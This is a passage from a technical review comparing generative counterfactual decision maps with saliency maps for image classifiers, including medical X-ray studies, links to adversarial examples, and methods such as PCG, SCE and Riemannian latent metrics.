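*Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest comparison between a generative method and saliency methods. The generative method gives each image a class code of eight numbers, which holds what distinguishes the classes, and a much longer individual code, which holds everything else.

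To train the encoder and decoder, the program takes two images from different classes, swaps their class codes and decodes the results. It penalises results that look unreal or don't belong to the new class. It then swaps the codes back and checks that this restores the original images. To explain a classifier's answer, the program keeps the image's individual code and moves its class code in a straight line towards another class. The differences between the decoded images form the map.

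Xie and colleagues tested the maps by covering the highest-ranked pixels one after another, each with a 7-by-7-pixel patch of random values. After each patch, they recorded how far the classifier's probability for the correct class had fallen. Their main score is the average fall over all steps and images, so a high score means that influential pixels were near the top of the map's ranking.

The decision-map method was compared with nine others on five datasets. Of the nine, five use gradients or similar signals inside the network, three use generative models, and the last is LIME.

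| Dataset | Class Association Embedding | Best of the nine rivals | Best of the five gradient-type methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 0.571 | 0.513 (LIME) | 0.365 |
| Brain tumours, first set | 0.116 | 0.105 (LAGAN) | 0.092 |
| Brain tumours, second set | 0.605 | 0.584 (StyLEx) | 0.504 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.917 | 0.912 (LAGAN) | 0.782 |
| Faces | 0.293 | 0.274 (LAGAN) | 0.145 |

Class Association Embedding came first on every dataset, and also on a second measure, the largest average fall at any step. Some of its leads are tiny, and the scores have no margins of error, so the difference of 0.005 on chest X-rays may be due to chance. The gap between the generative and gradient-type methods is more convincing, because two of the other three generative methods, LAGAN and ICAM-reg, also beat all five gradient-type methods on every dataset. One of those five, TS-CAM, used its own classifier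 instead of the one the other methods explained. Latent Shift was not in the comparison.

As in other covering tests, the classifier may react to the patches. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, LIME marked an area of a retinal scan that was outside the tissue. Covering that area lowered the classifier's score, though not enough to change its answer. Xie and colleagues call the mark a false positive because the disease was elsewhere. But the score fell, so the classifier was responding either to something in that area or to the patch. Calling the mark false judges it by where the disease is, which is the same mistake as treating overlap as faithfulness.

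Class Association Embedding also doesn't follow the classifier's gradient, so, like LeapFactual, it can mark a feature that the classifier ignores.

### Checking that the outline matters to the model

An expert's outline would be a better reference if one first checked that the model depends on the region inside it. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, did this for models that take an image with a written question and reply in words. For each X-ray, they asked whether there was evidence of a finding that experts had marked with a box. They kept the case only if it passed three checks:

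- The model answered correctly.
- The answer changed after RadEdit, a diffusion model for editing X-rays, removed the finding from the box.
- The answer stayed the same after RadEdit edited everything outside the box.

Across six models and three collections of X-rays, only 1.4% to 20.3% of the questions passed all three checks. On one collection, Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the questions correctly, but just 3% passed. Every question was about a finding that was present, so a model could get them all right by always answering "yes". Some questions may also have failed because RadEdit left traces of the disease behind.

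Xiong and colleagues then used the surviving cases to test 11 existing methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and sliding a black patch across the image. None found the validated regions reliably. On one collection, the method with the highest IoU (0.39) covered 99.9% of the experts' regions, but only 39% of the area it marked was inside them. Tuning the cutoff on separate images raised the average IoU of Integrated Gradients from 0.13 to 0.26.

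Their own method, MedFocus, blacks out whole anatomical regions, such as the left lung, and picks the one whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's answer. Its overlap averaged 0.38. Filling the regions with realistic tissue generated by RadEdit, instead of black, lowered the average to 0.32.

None of the 11 methods searches a latent space, so the results don't rank decision maps against saliency maps, but they provide a fairer reference for that comparison. The answer depends on a validated region, but the model may also use evidence elsewhere. The checks may also exclude findings that depend on the whole image. Xiong and colleagues give the example of the heart's width relative to the chest, which doctors usually use to judge whether a heart is enlarged.

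Newer and larger models also give correct answers that don't depend on the marked region. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial models on X-rays, colonoscopy pictures and other scans. They erased each lesion by inpainting and, as a control, made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image. The models answered correctly on 83% to 89% of the images with lesions. After the lesion was erased, they still reported it in 41% to 62% of cases, while they reported a lesion in 9% to 31% of images that had never contained one.

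Leftover traces of the lesions can't easily explain all of this. The models still reported the finding 43% of the time on 20 erasures that specialists had accepted. When this happens, a map that marked the lesion would match the expert's outline perfectly, even though the model's output would have been the same without the lesion.

Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on images edited in this way. It identified only 9.6% of the erased lesions as present, but it had no advantage on pairs of unedited colonoscopy images from the same patient, one with a growth and one without. Results on edited images may therefore not apply to real ones.

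*Don't Just Look, Intervene* (Jojic, Li and Zhou, 2026) labels visual evidence without an expert. It defines this evidence as the regions that change a model's answers when altered. A program proposes regions, alters them and measures the effect. It then combines the results from several models, which makes the labels more widely useful but less specific to any one model.

### Why two correct maps can disagree

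Even if a perfect test existed and both maps passed it, they could still mark different pixels, because a saliency map concerns changes to single pixels, while a decision map concerns changes that the decoder can generate.

The equations for the search make the difference exact. For pixel i, the saliency map shows

Sᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

and for a small step of size λ, the decision map shows approximately

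Mᵢ = λ |Σₖ Kᵢₖ (∂f/∂xₖ)|, where K = JJᵀ

Here J is the decoder's Jacobian, and Kᵢₖ measures how strongly the decoder tends to change pixels i and k together. The first formula uses only the gradient at pixel i, while the second adds up the gradients at all the pixels that change with pixel i. For small steps from the same image, the two maps would be proportional if the decoder changed every pixel independently and by the same amount, but such a decoder would not protect against adversarial examples.

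A saliency map and a decision map can both be correct and still mark different pixels. This happens, for example, when a classifier judges heart size from the left border alone, but the decoder can only widen or narrow the heart on both sides at once. With one pixel on each border, the pixel gradient is (1, 0), so the saliency map marks only the left border, which is the one the classifier uses. The decoder changes both pixels equally, so the decision map marks both borders, showing how this decoder would redraw the heart to change the score.

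A saliency map can also show something that a decision map misses. If the classifier responds to a letter printed in the corner of the X-ray and the decoder can't draw that letter, the letter can appear in the saliency map but won't appear in the decision map. The four-pixel example showed the same kind of loss.

A saliency map normally describes the effect of tiny changes to the original image, while Latent Shift makes larger changes to a reconstruction of that image.

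The two kinds of map should agree when the pixels that change together are also the ones the classifier responds to. *A General Bézier Tree Encoding Counterfactual Framework for Retinal-Vessel-Mediated Disease Analysis* (2026) gives three examples of retinal images edited to make the blood vessels more twisted. The predicted probability of diabetic eye disease rose from below 0.17 to above 0.93, and Grad-CAM marked the twisted vessels for both classifiers tested. The examples were selected, and the edit twisted the vessels directly instead of following a classifier's gradient.

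When the maps disagree, one can often find out why by making further edits. In the heart example, one could move the left border alone, then the right border alone. Only the first edit would change the score.

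## Does the search find a meaningful feature or an adversarial trick?

A search might lower a classifier's score for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) by narrowing the heart in the image, and a doctor can compare that change with what she knows about hearts. If the search instead changes the texture faintly and leaves the heart the same size, she learns only that the classifier reacts to that texture. Either change flips the classifier's answer and can produce a tidy map. Both also solve the same mathematical problem, so researchers disagree about whether counterfactual images and adversarial examples are different things.

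### One problem with two names

Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one and d(x, x′) the distance between them. The problem is to

minimise d(x, x′) subject to the classifier giving x′ the target class

*Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) points out that researchers had used this computation to make adversarial examples since 2014, three years before Wachter and colleagues proposed it for explaining decisions. Wachter and colleagues knew of the overlap and attributed adversarial examples to distance measures that favour tiny changes to many variables, and to images that lie outside the space of real ones.

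Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Jiawei Su and colleagues found that changing a single pixel was usually enough to make a network misclassify an image. No change could be sparser, yet it explains nothing. Adversarial images also still work when printed and photographed with a cheap camera, so they can exist in the real world.

Browne and Swift distinguish a meaningful feature from an adversarial trick by whether people can understand what the search changed. A search over a loan application changes the applicant's income, which the applicant understands, but the same search over a photograph changes the redness of a pixel, which means nothing to a person. They suggest that a good explanation of an image classifier would use larger units, such as saying that the network would have answered "car" instead of "building" if a hidden unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. But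 many hidden units have no such clear meaning, including one that researchers found responded to cats, foxes and cars.

The numbers in a latent code describe larger units of an image than pixels do, but they have no predefined meanings either. Someone has to look at the decoded image and judge what changed.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, looks for a distinction that doesn't depend on the viewer's aims. He imagines a perfect classifier, one that gives the correct label to every image that has one. We could still ask it for the nearest 9 to a given 3, so counterfactuals exist. But nobody could fool it, so adversarial examples don't. The two therefore can't be the same thing, and he defines them as follows:

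- A counterfactual is the nearest input that gets a different answer, whether or not that answer is correct.
- An adversarial example is an input within some chosen distance that gets a different answer, and the answer is wrong.

The doctor can test for this by showing a colleague the altered X-ray without the classifier's answer. If the colleague still sees an enlarged heart and the classifier no longer detects one, the search has found an adversarial example.

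Closeness also matters for maps. If narrowing the heart is enough to change the classifier's answer, but the search also brightens the ribs, the map will mark the ribs as if changing them had been necessary. Latent Shift aims to lower the score by a set amount rather than find the nearest image with a different answer, so its images are not strictly counterfactuals by this definition.

Freiesleben also explains why solving the shared problem usually yields adversarial examples for images. Training photographs of different classes lie far apart and fill a tiny part of the space of possible images. The nearest input that the classifier labels differently is therefore probably unlike the training images, and the classifier is unreliable on such inputs. He doubts that a better distance measure would fix this, because many adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, and any sensible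 measure would also put them close to the originals.

### When an attack and an explanation coincide

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the algorithms themselves. Take a linear score f(x) = w · x + b, where w lists the weight of each variable. Wachter and colleagues' search for a target score s, with weight λ on the squared distance, changes the input by

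δ = (s − f(x)) w / (‖w‖² + λ)

DeepFool, a well-known attack, takes the shortest step to a score of zero:

δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

With s = 0, the two become identical as λ approaches zero. The paper gives a different λ for an exact match, but that value doesn't fit the paper's own formula. If w = (3, 4) and the score is −5, both change the input by (0.6, 0.8), which adds 5 to the score.

The link between explanations and attacks is even closer for methods that search a latent space. C-CHVAE, an explanation method, and Natural Adversarial Example, an attack, both look for the smallest latent perturbation that flips the classifier's answer. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the two have the same objective if they share an encoder and a generator and no variable has to stay fixed. On data used to predict income and decide on bail, ranking the variables by how much each method changed them gave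 nearly the same order, with average correlations between 0.90 and 1.00.

None of these data were images. The agreement may mean that the explanations are no better than attacks, or that attacks on such records change things people understand, such as working hours. In either case, the difference between a meaningful change and a trick can't come from the algorithm.

### Why a realistic image can still be a trick

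Cohen and colleagues relied on the decoder to make that separation, by keeping the search among realistic X-rays.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold. But it also found adversarial examples on the manifold, including when a generative model was used to approximate it.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the latent code is a single number, the width of the heart as a share of the width of the chest, and doctors call anything above 0.50 enlarged. The classifier gives the same label as the doctors except between 0.545 and 0.550, where its score dips and it outputs "normal". The search starts from a patient at 0.560, narrows the heart a little at a time and stops at 0.550, where the label flips. Every image along the way is a realistic X-ray, but the heart is still enlarged and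 has narrowed by only a hundredth of the chest's width. The map marks the borders of the heart, so it looks like a sensible explanation of the decision.

Any classifier that makes mistakes on real images has regions like this, because a misclassified real image lies on the manifold by definition. Consistent with this, *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* found that classifiers that better resist these examples also tend to be more accurate on new data. A real latent code has thousands of directions, and a dip in any of them may be enough.

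A decoder can rule out many adversarial tricks but not all of them, since some attacks now work by searching a latent space. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) adds a change δ to the latent code of a variational autoencoder and penalises the length of δ, much as the searches for decision maps do. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) attacks images in a similar way, using the encoder and decoder of a diffusion model.

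### Measuring distance through the decoder

Some researchers blame the way the search measures distance. In the four-pixel example, rescaling one number in the code changed the decision map because the search measured distance in the code.

The remedy is to measure each step by the change it makes to the image. A small step δ changes the image by Jδ, where J is the decoder's Jacobian, so its squared length becomes

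‖Jδ‖² = δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀJ

The table G is called a pullback metric because it carries distances between images back to the codes. It varies from one code to another, as the scale of a flat map of the Earth varies with latitude. Geometry with a varying measure of length is called Riemannian. The direction that raises the score fastest per unit of change in the image is now G⁻¹g rather than the latent gradient g.

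In the rescaled example, g = (2, 4), and G has 2 and 8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so G⁻¹g = (1, 0.5). The second number changes half as much as the first, but each unit of change has twice the effect on its pixels. All four pixels therefore change equally, and the map is flat, as it was before the rescaling.

Paraskevas Pegios and colleagues used this corrected step to search for counterfactuals. It removes the dependence on scale, but it also removes a protection. The uncorrected step changes the image by JJᵀ∇f, which weakens any pattern that the decoder draws faintly. The corrected step changes it by

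J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇f

which keeps, at full strength, every part of the pixel gradient that the decoder can draw at all. With a normalizing flow, which can draw any pattern, this is simply the pixel gradient, the direction of an ordinary adversarial attack.

The weakness is that the distance between images is still measured in pixels. Pegios and colleagues also tried measuring it in the last layer of the classifier under study, but Zaher and colleagues object that this layer shares the classifier's vulnerability to adversarial tricks.

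### Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics

Zaher and colleagues measure distance with a different network that has had adversarial training. During this training, a program repeatedly alters images, within a set limit, to fool the network, and the network learns to label the altered images correctly. Studies have found that networks trained this way respond more to features that people also notice.

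The chosen network is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Let hₖ(x) be the activity that image x produces in layer k, and Nₖ the number of values in that layer. The squared distance between two images is

Σₖ (1/Nₖ) ‖hₖ(x) − hₖ(x′)‖²

summed over early, middle and late layers. Dividing by Nₖ stops large layers from dominating. Pulling this distance back through the decoder gives a new metric on the latent code.

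A geodesic is a shortest path under a given metric, as a great circle is on a globe. The method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), searches for a whole path instead of moving a single code. To turn a cat into a dog, the program works in two phases:

1. Encode the cat and any photograph of a dog, and place a row of codes on the straight line between them. For 200 steps, keep both ends fixed and adjust the codes in between to minimise the path's energy, which is proportional to the sum of the squared distances between neighbouring images.
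2. For another 300 steps, let the dog's end move as well, and add the classifier's loss for "dog" at that end, with a weight that grows fivefold every 50 steps. At regular intervals, find the point on the path that is nearest to the cat and already gets the label "dog", make it the new end, and fill in the shortened path with extra codes.

Squaring the distances favours even steps. Two steps of 2 give 4 + 4 = 8, while steps of 1 and 3 cover the same distance but give 1 + 9 = 10. The classifier's loss is needed in the second phase because minimising the energy alone would move the dog's end back to the cat. When Zaher and colleagues fixed the loss's weight at its small starting value, 37% of the ends kept the target label, compared with 95% when the weight grew.

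The choice of dog has little effect on the result. Zaher and colleagues ran the program 15 times for each cat, with a different dog each time. On a standard measure of perceptual difference, the 15 results differed from one another about a fifth as much as two random dogs do.

The paper's explanation for the method's success, that the metric heavily penalizes brittle changes, is less convincing. Brittle changes are the faint ones that fool ordinary networks, and adversarial training teaches a network to ignore them. By the formula, a change that hardly alters the robust network's activity gets a small penalty, so brittle changes should too.

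The starting point may matter more than the metric. PCG begins with a real dog, which the classifier already labels correctly, and moves back towards the cat for as long as the classifier still labels the image a dog. It therefore has little need to add anything that fools the classifier. The four methods that Zaher and colleagues compared with PCG all started from the cat and had to find a way across the decision boundary, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the metric from that of the starting point.

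### Similar flip rates, very different images

The main test used photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, a StyleGAN2 generator, and ordinary classifiers that each distinguished between two of the three animal groups.

Robust FID is FID calculated with an adversarially trained network. Here it compares the counterfactuals with real images of the target class, and a lower score is better.

The semantic margin is calculated separately for each image. For a cat turned into a dog, the program finds the 16 training images of dogs and the 16 of other animals that are nearest to the result, again using an adversarially trained network to measure distance. The margin is the average distance to the other animals minus the average distance to the dogs. If these are 5.0 and 4.3, the margin is 0.7, and the result is closer to the dogs. A negative margin means it is still closer to the other animals.

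| Method | Flip rate | FID | Robust FID | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | 18.5 | 50.1 | −0.48 |
| Plain descent | 92% | 23.5 | 46.7 | −0.14 |
| Riemannian, pixel distance | 96% | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| Riemannian, classifier's last layer | 94% | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 |
| PCG | 95% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.74 |

REVISE has the highest flip rate and the worst semantic margin. It changed the classifier's answer almost every time, usually without making the animal more like its new label as measured by the second network. The flip rate therefore doesn't distinguish a meaningful change from an adversarial trick.

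Pixel distance also can't show whether the search found a meaningful feature or an adversarial trick. On a common measure, REVISE's images were the closest to the originals, at 0.73 compared with 1.14 for PCG. But when measured with a robust network, REVISE's images were nearly nine times as far from the originals as PCG's, at 2.70 compared with 0.31.

Zaher and colleagues describe the failures of REVISE and plain descent as off the manifold, but they define the manifold as whatever the generator can produce, so none of its images can be off it. Their examples, which include a face stretched out of shape and a leaf with an unnatural spike, are better described as images that the generator can produce but that would not appear in real photographs.

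PCG also has an advantage in the scoring, because it minimises distance in the features of an adversarially trained network, and the two measures on which it leads most clearly use such features. Zaher and colleagues reply that they used separate networks, with a ResNet-50 guiding the search and an Inception-V3 supplying the robust distances and the semantic margin. This rules out images that merely exploit quirks of the ResNet-50, but the measures still aren't independent of the search, because adversarial training tends to push both networks towards the same kinds of features.

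Another of their measures gives the share of each change that follows the directions considered natural under a given metric, and the scores depend heavily on which metric is used. The pixel-based Riemannian method scored highest under the pixel metric, with 0.82, but only 0.21 under the robust metric. PCG scored 0.65 under the pixel metric and 0.91 under the robust one.

PCG still does best on the ordinary measures, with the lowest FID and the smallest distance from the originals as measured by a standard VGG-16 network that was not used in the search. The size of its lead is less certain, because the paper reports a semantic margin of 0.74 in one place and 0.42 in another for what appears to be the same default setting, without explaining the difference. Both are far above the other methods' margins, but human judgments would be better evidence than either. *SCOOTER* (2025) offers a framework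 for collecting such judgments on adversarial images, including some made by searching a diffusion model's latent space.

### Does a human-like metric hide what the classifier uses?

The classifier might tell cats from dogs partly by a faint texture that people can't see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples arise from patterns like this, which help predict the label but which people don't use. On this view, REVISE's images are accurate evidence about the classifier, even though people can't interpret them.

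PCG would turn the cat into a convincing dog, and the classifier would label it "dog". The image would not show which features changed the label. A real dog's texture may appear along with the ears and muzzle, and that texture may have changed the label, even though a reader would conclude that the classifier responds to ears and muzzles.

An experiment by Zaher and colleagues suggests that the worry is serious. When they reran plain descent on an adversarially trained classifier, robust FID fell from 39.7 to 16.6, and most of the results looked like plausible animals. The search was the same in both cases, so the poor images had come largely from the ordinary classifier. A method that produces clean images for the ordinary classifier too leaves out something true about it. Zaher and colleagues consider it a strength that PCG's behaviour depends mainly on the robust metric, whether or not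 the classifier is robust. But an explanation of a classifier should change when the classifier changes.

The metric may also be less reliable for chest X-rays. Zaher and colleagues trust it most when the robust network and the generator deal with similar images, and the network they used was trained on everyday photographs. They did test PCG on photographs of diseased leaves, but chest X-rays differ more from everyday photographs than leaf photographs do.

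### Testing the change on a copy of the classifier

By contrast, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, would prefer a poor image that correctly reveals a classifier's flaw to a beautiful one that doesn't. They are concerned about dips like the one in the heart example, which reflect local accidents in the score rather than how it varies overall.

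Like its successor SCE-LITE-HQ, their Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) follows the gradient of a smoother surrogate instead of the classifier's own. The surrogate learns from ordinary, blended and adversarially altered images, which tends to average out narrow dips. The gradient also passes through a diffusion model, which filters out unrealistic changes. The search still stops when the original classifier's answer flips, so it could end in a dip on the direct route, but the surrogate doesn't steer it towards dips elsewhere.

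To check the results, Bender and colleagues train another imitation of the classifier from a different random start. The non-adversarial rate is

images that flip both the classifier and the new copy / images that flip the classifier

The reasoning is that a trick depends on accidental details of one network's weights, so it should fail on a copy of the classifier with different weights, while a change to a feature the classifier generally uses should also affect the copy. The copy learns from the classifier's outputs rather than the original labels, so it should also inherit the classifier's biases.

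The table gives the flip rate followed by the non-adversarial rate, both as percentages. ACE, DiME and FastDiME are earlier methods that also use diffusion models.

| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 99.0, 98.0 | 100, 91.0 | 100, 78.0 | 81.0, 92.6 |
| Blond hair | 51.0, 80.4 | 92.0, 64.1 | 75.0, 52.3 | 91.0, 97.8 |
| Smiling, with a planted tag | 34.0, 55.9 | 88.5, 12.4 | 57.5, 14.8 | 94.0, 100 |
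| The same, vision transformer | 59.0, 54.6 | 90.0, 15.6 | 75.0, 10.7 | 66.5, 63.9 |
| Grey squares | 3.4, 100 | 31.9, 28.4 | 24.0, 36.7 | 100, 96.1 |
| Tissue samples | 56.5, 29.2 | 93.0, 44.6 | 77.5, 60.0 | 53.0, 100 |

In the third row, DiME flipped 88.5% of the answers, but only 12.4% of those flips, or about 11% of all its attempts, carried over to the copy. All four methods search with a diffusion model, so a model of realistic images was not enough to prevent flips that don't carry over.

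The diffusion model did help, though. On the grey squares, removing it from SCE cut the non-adversarial rate from 96.1% to 41.4%. Removing the smoothing cut the flip rate from 100% to 2%.

The non-adversarial rate ignores failed attempts, so it should be read alongside the flip rate. ACE scores 100% on the squares, but it flipped the classifier's decision in only 3.4% of cases. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that produced a non-adversarial flip. On the plain smiling task, SCE has the lowest share, at 75%, compared with 97% for ACE.

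As with SCE-LITE-HQ, the test favours the method that follows a surrogate, because the test also uses an imitation of the classifier. An adversarial trick can pass because many adversarial examples transfer from one network to another, and *Latent Transfer Attack* is built to produce ones that do. A genuine feature can also fail the test if the imitation did not learn to use it.

The grey squares allow a more direct check. Each picture shows a small square on a plain background, and the label depends on the square's brightness. In the training pictures, the background's brightness was correlated with the square's, and the classifier learned to use the background instead. A counterfactual that reflects what the classifier uses should therefore change the background. Bender and colleagues measured how often each method mainly changed the background, then divided that by how often the background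 was the dominant feature. SCE scored 104%, ACE 37%, FastDiME 7% and DiME 0%. DiME flipped nearly a third of the classifier's answers, but never mainly by changing the background.

They also measured whether the images could help repair a classifier. A simulated user who knew the correct labels used the counterfactuals to propose new training data. For the squares, retraining with SCE's images removed 93% of the classifier's errors, compared with 9% for DiME's. A real user would not know all the correct labels, so these figures are probably optimistic, but the gap between the methods is large.

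On the smiling task, SCE found two ways to lower the classifier's score: covering the smile with heavy make-up, and drawing a dark outline around the face while leaving the smile unchanged. By Freiesleben's definition, the second image is adversarial because the person is still smiling but the classifier now gives the wrong answer. Yet the outline is clearly visible, and it shows the developer that the classifier responds to something other than the mouth.

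## How much of the map comes from the decoder?

Every altered image depends on the generative model as well as the classifier, and a decision map doesn't separate their effects. SCE, for example, could show the developer a dark outline only because its diffusion model could generate one. Kelly and colleagues point out that the search can also introduce artefacts into the map.

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) tests what difference changing the classifier makes. It uses REVISE, which searches the latent code of a variational autoencoder, to explain two groups of networks that made predictions from housing data. One group was trained only to classify, and the other was also trained to generate realistic data. REVISE's altered inputs were about equally far from real examples of the target class, at 0.58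 for the first group and 0.59 for the second. ECCCo, which relies on what the classifier has learned about the data instead of a decoder, scored 1.94 for the first group and 0.69 for the second. On handwritten digits, REVISE scored 0.301 for both classifiers.

Unlike REVISE's results, ECCCo's show which networks have learned less realistic features. These scores measure only realism, so REVISE may still have changed different variables for each group. But if a doctor trusts a classifier because its counterfactual images look convincing, that realism may come from the decoder rather than the classifier.

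### Details that the decoder leaves out

A decision map can't show a detail that is missing from the reconstruction, and in the Latent Shift study, reconstruction usually lowered the classifiers' scores. If every score fell by the same amount, it would matter little, because lowering the cutoff for a positive answer would compensate. A smaller gap between the scores of diseased and healthy X-rays would be more serious.

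The table shows this gap for three classifiers, all used with the same decoder. The figures are from Cohen and colleagues, and each average is over 500 X-rays.

| Classifier and condition | Average score with the condition, before and after | Average score without it, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRV-all, enlarged heart | 0.53, 0.40 | 0.19, 0.13 | 0.34, 0.27 |
| XRV-mimic, enlarged heart | 0.60, 0.57 | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.18, 0.17 |
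| JF Healthcare, enlarged heart | 0.70, 0.50 | 0.29, 0.36 | 0.41, 0.14 |
| XRV-all, fluid | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.22, 0.19 | 0.33, 0.26 |
| XRV-mimic, fluid | 0.60, 0.48 | 0.33, 0.26 | 0.27, 0.22 |
| JF Healthcare, fluid | 0.54, 0.32 | 0.18, 0.22 | 0.36, 0.10 |

For the JF Healthcare classifier, reconstruction removed about two-thirds of the gap for enlarged hearts and nearly three-quarters of the gap for fluid. The decoder either loses details that this classifier uses or adds something, such as blur, that distorts the classifier's scores. The average score for X-rays with fluid also fell from just above the 0.5 cutoff to well below it, so for many patients the search probably starts from an image that the classifier already labels as free of fluid.

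The evidence may still be present in a form that the classifier doesn't recognise. Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2026), in *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion*, trained new classifiers on reconstructions from five kinds of autoencoder, using four medical datasets. Overall, these did not perform significantly worse than classifiers trained on the original images. But with an autoencoder called MedVAE, accuracy on chest X-rays, averaged over the classes, was 0.205, compared with 0.263 for the original images. Fine-tuning MedVAE on those X-rays improved the result. However, a doctor usually wants to explain an existing classifier that wasn't trained on reconstructions, and good results from a retrained classifier don't show that the existing one can recognise the evidence in them.

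### The length of the code

A longer code holds more detail, but in Cohen and colleagues' work, longer codes also made the changes spotty. When the code was too short, the reconstruction lost small features such as the ribs.

The four-pixel example shows why extra capacity can make a map spotty. Its decoder can only change pixels in pairs, so a pixel gradient of (4, −2, 1, 1) gives a flat decision map. Now add a third number that draws the pattern (1, −1, 0, 0), brightening the first pixel and darkening the second. The latent gradient becomes (2, 2, 6), and a step along it changes the image in proportion to

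2(1, 1, 0, 0) + 2(0, 0, 1, 1) + 6(1, −1, 0, 0) = (8, −4, 2, 2)

This is exactly twice the pixel gradient, so one extra number has turned the decision map into the saliency map. The exact match depends on the pattern chosen, but in general, a decoder that can draw more patterns lets through more of the pixel gradient, including the parts that produce adversarial changes.

The developer therefore has to choose a code length, and that choice can predetermine what the map shows. Cohen and colleagues tuned their autoencoder to represent the diseases they were studying, judging the results partly by eye, and they expect it to represent other diseases less well. If a developer picks the length at which the heart changes size smoothly, the decoder will tend to produce changes in heart size for any classifier that responds to them at all. A smooth change in the heart is then weaker evidence that the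 classifier relies mainly on heart size.

Reconstruction error alone isn't enough to choose a decoder. Late in training, the error on new X-rays kept falling, but the maps overlapped less with experts' outlines. Cohen and colleagues suspect that learning small details made the decoder worse at controlling large features.

*The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis* (2026) found a similar conflict in systems that generate new scans. It compared 27 systems for CT scans and 24 for chest X-rays. In both groups, reconstruction error was lowest at a compression factor of 4, but new images were most realistic, as measured by FID, at a factor of 16. The CT system with the best reconstructions ranked 22nd for realism. The conflict was milder for X-rays, where the system with the best reconstructions ranked third. Decision maps alter an existing scan instead of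 generating a new one, so these rankings may not apply to them. Still, the results show that good reconstructions don't guarantee good images elsewhere in the latent space.

### Features that change together

*LeapFactual* describes a latent code as a mixture of two kinds of information:

z = m(c, r)

Here c stands for the features that determine the class, r for everything else, and m for the way the generative model combines them. For a handwritten digit, c is which digit it is and r is the handwriting style. A good counterfactual would change c and keep r the same. But an ordinary autoencoder doesn't separate the two in its code, so moving the code towards a different digit may also change the slant or thickness of the strokes.

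In medicine, such a tie could add a false clue to the map. Suppose that many patients with enlarged hearts in the decoder's training data also had pacemakers. The decoder might learn a direction in the code that both enlarges the heart and draws a pacemaker. A search that lowers the classifier's score for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) would then shrink the heart and fade the pacemaker. The map would mark both, even if the classifier ignored pacemakers.

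Dombrowski and colleagues' results suggest that class features are hard to isolate in the code. They trained some classifiers directly on the codes and others on the images decoded from them. For skin lesions, the classifiers trained on codes were at least 18 percentage points less accurate than those trained on decoded images, whichever autoencoder they used. The codes contained the class information, since the decoder could recover it, but the classifiers trained on them had trouble extracting it. The researchers suspect that the autoencoders spread this information over fine patterns and combinations of channels.

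Features that occur together in the training data don't always change together, although *LeapFactual* treats the mixing as inevitable in ordinary autoencoders. In a 2023 study of faces, Cohen and colleagues lowered one classifier's score and measured how much other classifiers' scores changed. The labels "male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in the photographs, yet lowering one of these scores hardly affected the other. The decoder had been trained on many of the same photographs, so it could have learned to tie the two features together.

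"Pointy nose" and "smiling" showed the opposite pattern, with labels that were only weakly correlated but scores that moved together strongly. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the classifier introduced the connection. The decoder could also have introduced it, although the weak correlation in the photographs makes this less likely.

### The scale of the code

Rescaling one number in the code of the original four-pixel example is enough to change the map. If z₁ draws the pattern (3, 3, 0, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0, 0), the latent gradient becomes (6, 2), and a step along it changes the image in proportion to

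6(3, 3, 0, 0) + 2(0, 0, 1, 1) = (18, 18, 2, 2)

The map was flat before, but now its first two pixels are nine times as bright as its last two, because the factor of 3 enters twice, once in the gradient and again when the decoder turns the latent step into pixels.

Multiplying the scale of every number by 3 would not distort the map, because Latent Shift adjusts λ until the score has changed by the desired amount. Only differences in scale between the numbers distort it. The optimiser also affects the map. Adam, which Goldwasser and Hooker used, adjusts the step for each number separately. In this example it would move both numbers equally, so the first two pixels would be three times as bright as the others rather than nine times.

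A natural remedy is to rescale the code so that every number varies by the same amount across the training images. The scale is then no longer arbitrary, but it depends on whose images are in the training data. If the brightness of the first pair of pixels varies three times as much as that of the second pair, this rescaling produces the patterns (3, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Two hospitals with different patients could therefore get different maps for the same classifier and X-ray.

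The Riemannian methods remove the dependence on scale, but they also bring faint adversarial patterns back to full strength.

### Using the classifier's own features

Some researchers try to remove the external encoder. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) object in *Looking in the Mirror* that the encoder introduces features unrelated to the classifier's. Their method, Mirror-CFE, uses the classifier's own internal features as the code.

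In many networks, the last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these features, so the boundary between two classes is flat. Let h be the features of an image, w the difference between the two classes' weights and b the difference between their constant terms. Mirror-CFE moves the features straight towards the boundary and out the other side, as if towards a reflection in a mirror:

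h′ = h − 2k(w · h + b) w / ‖w‖²

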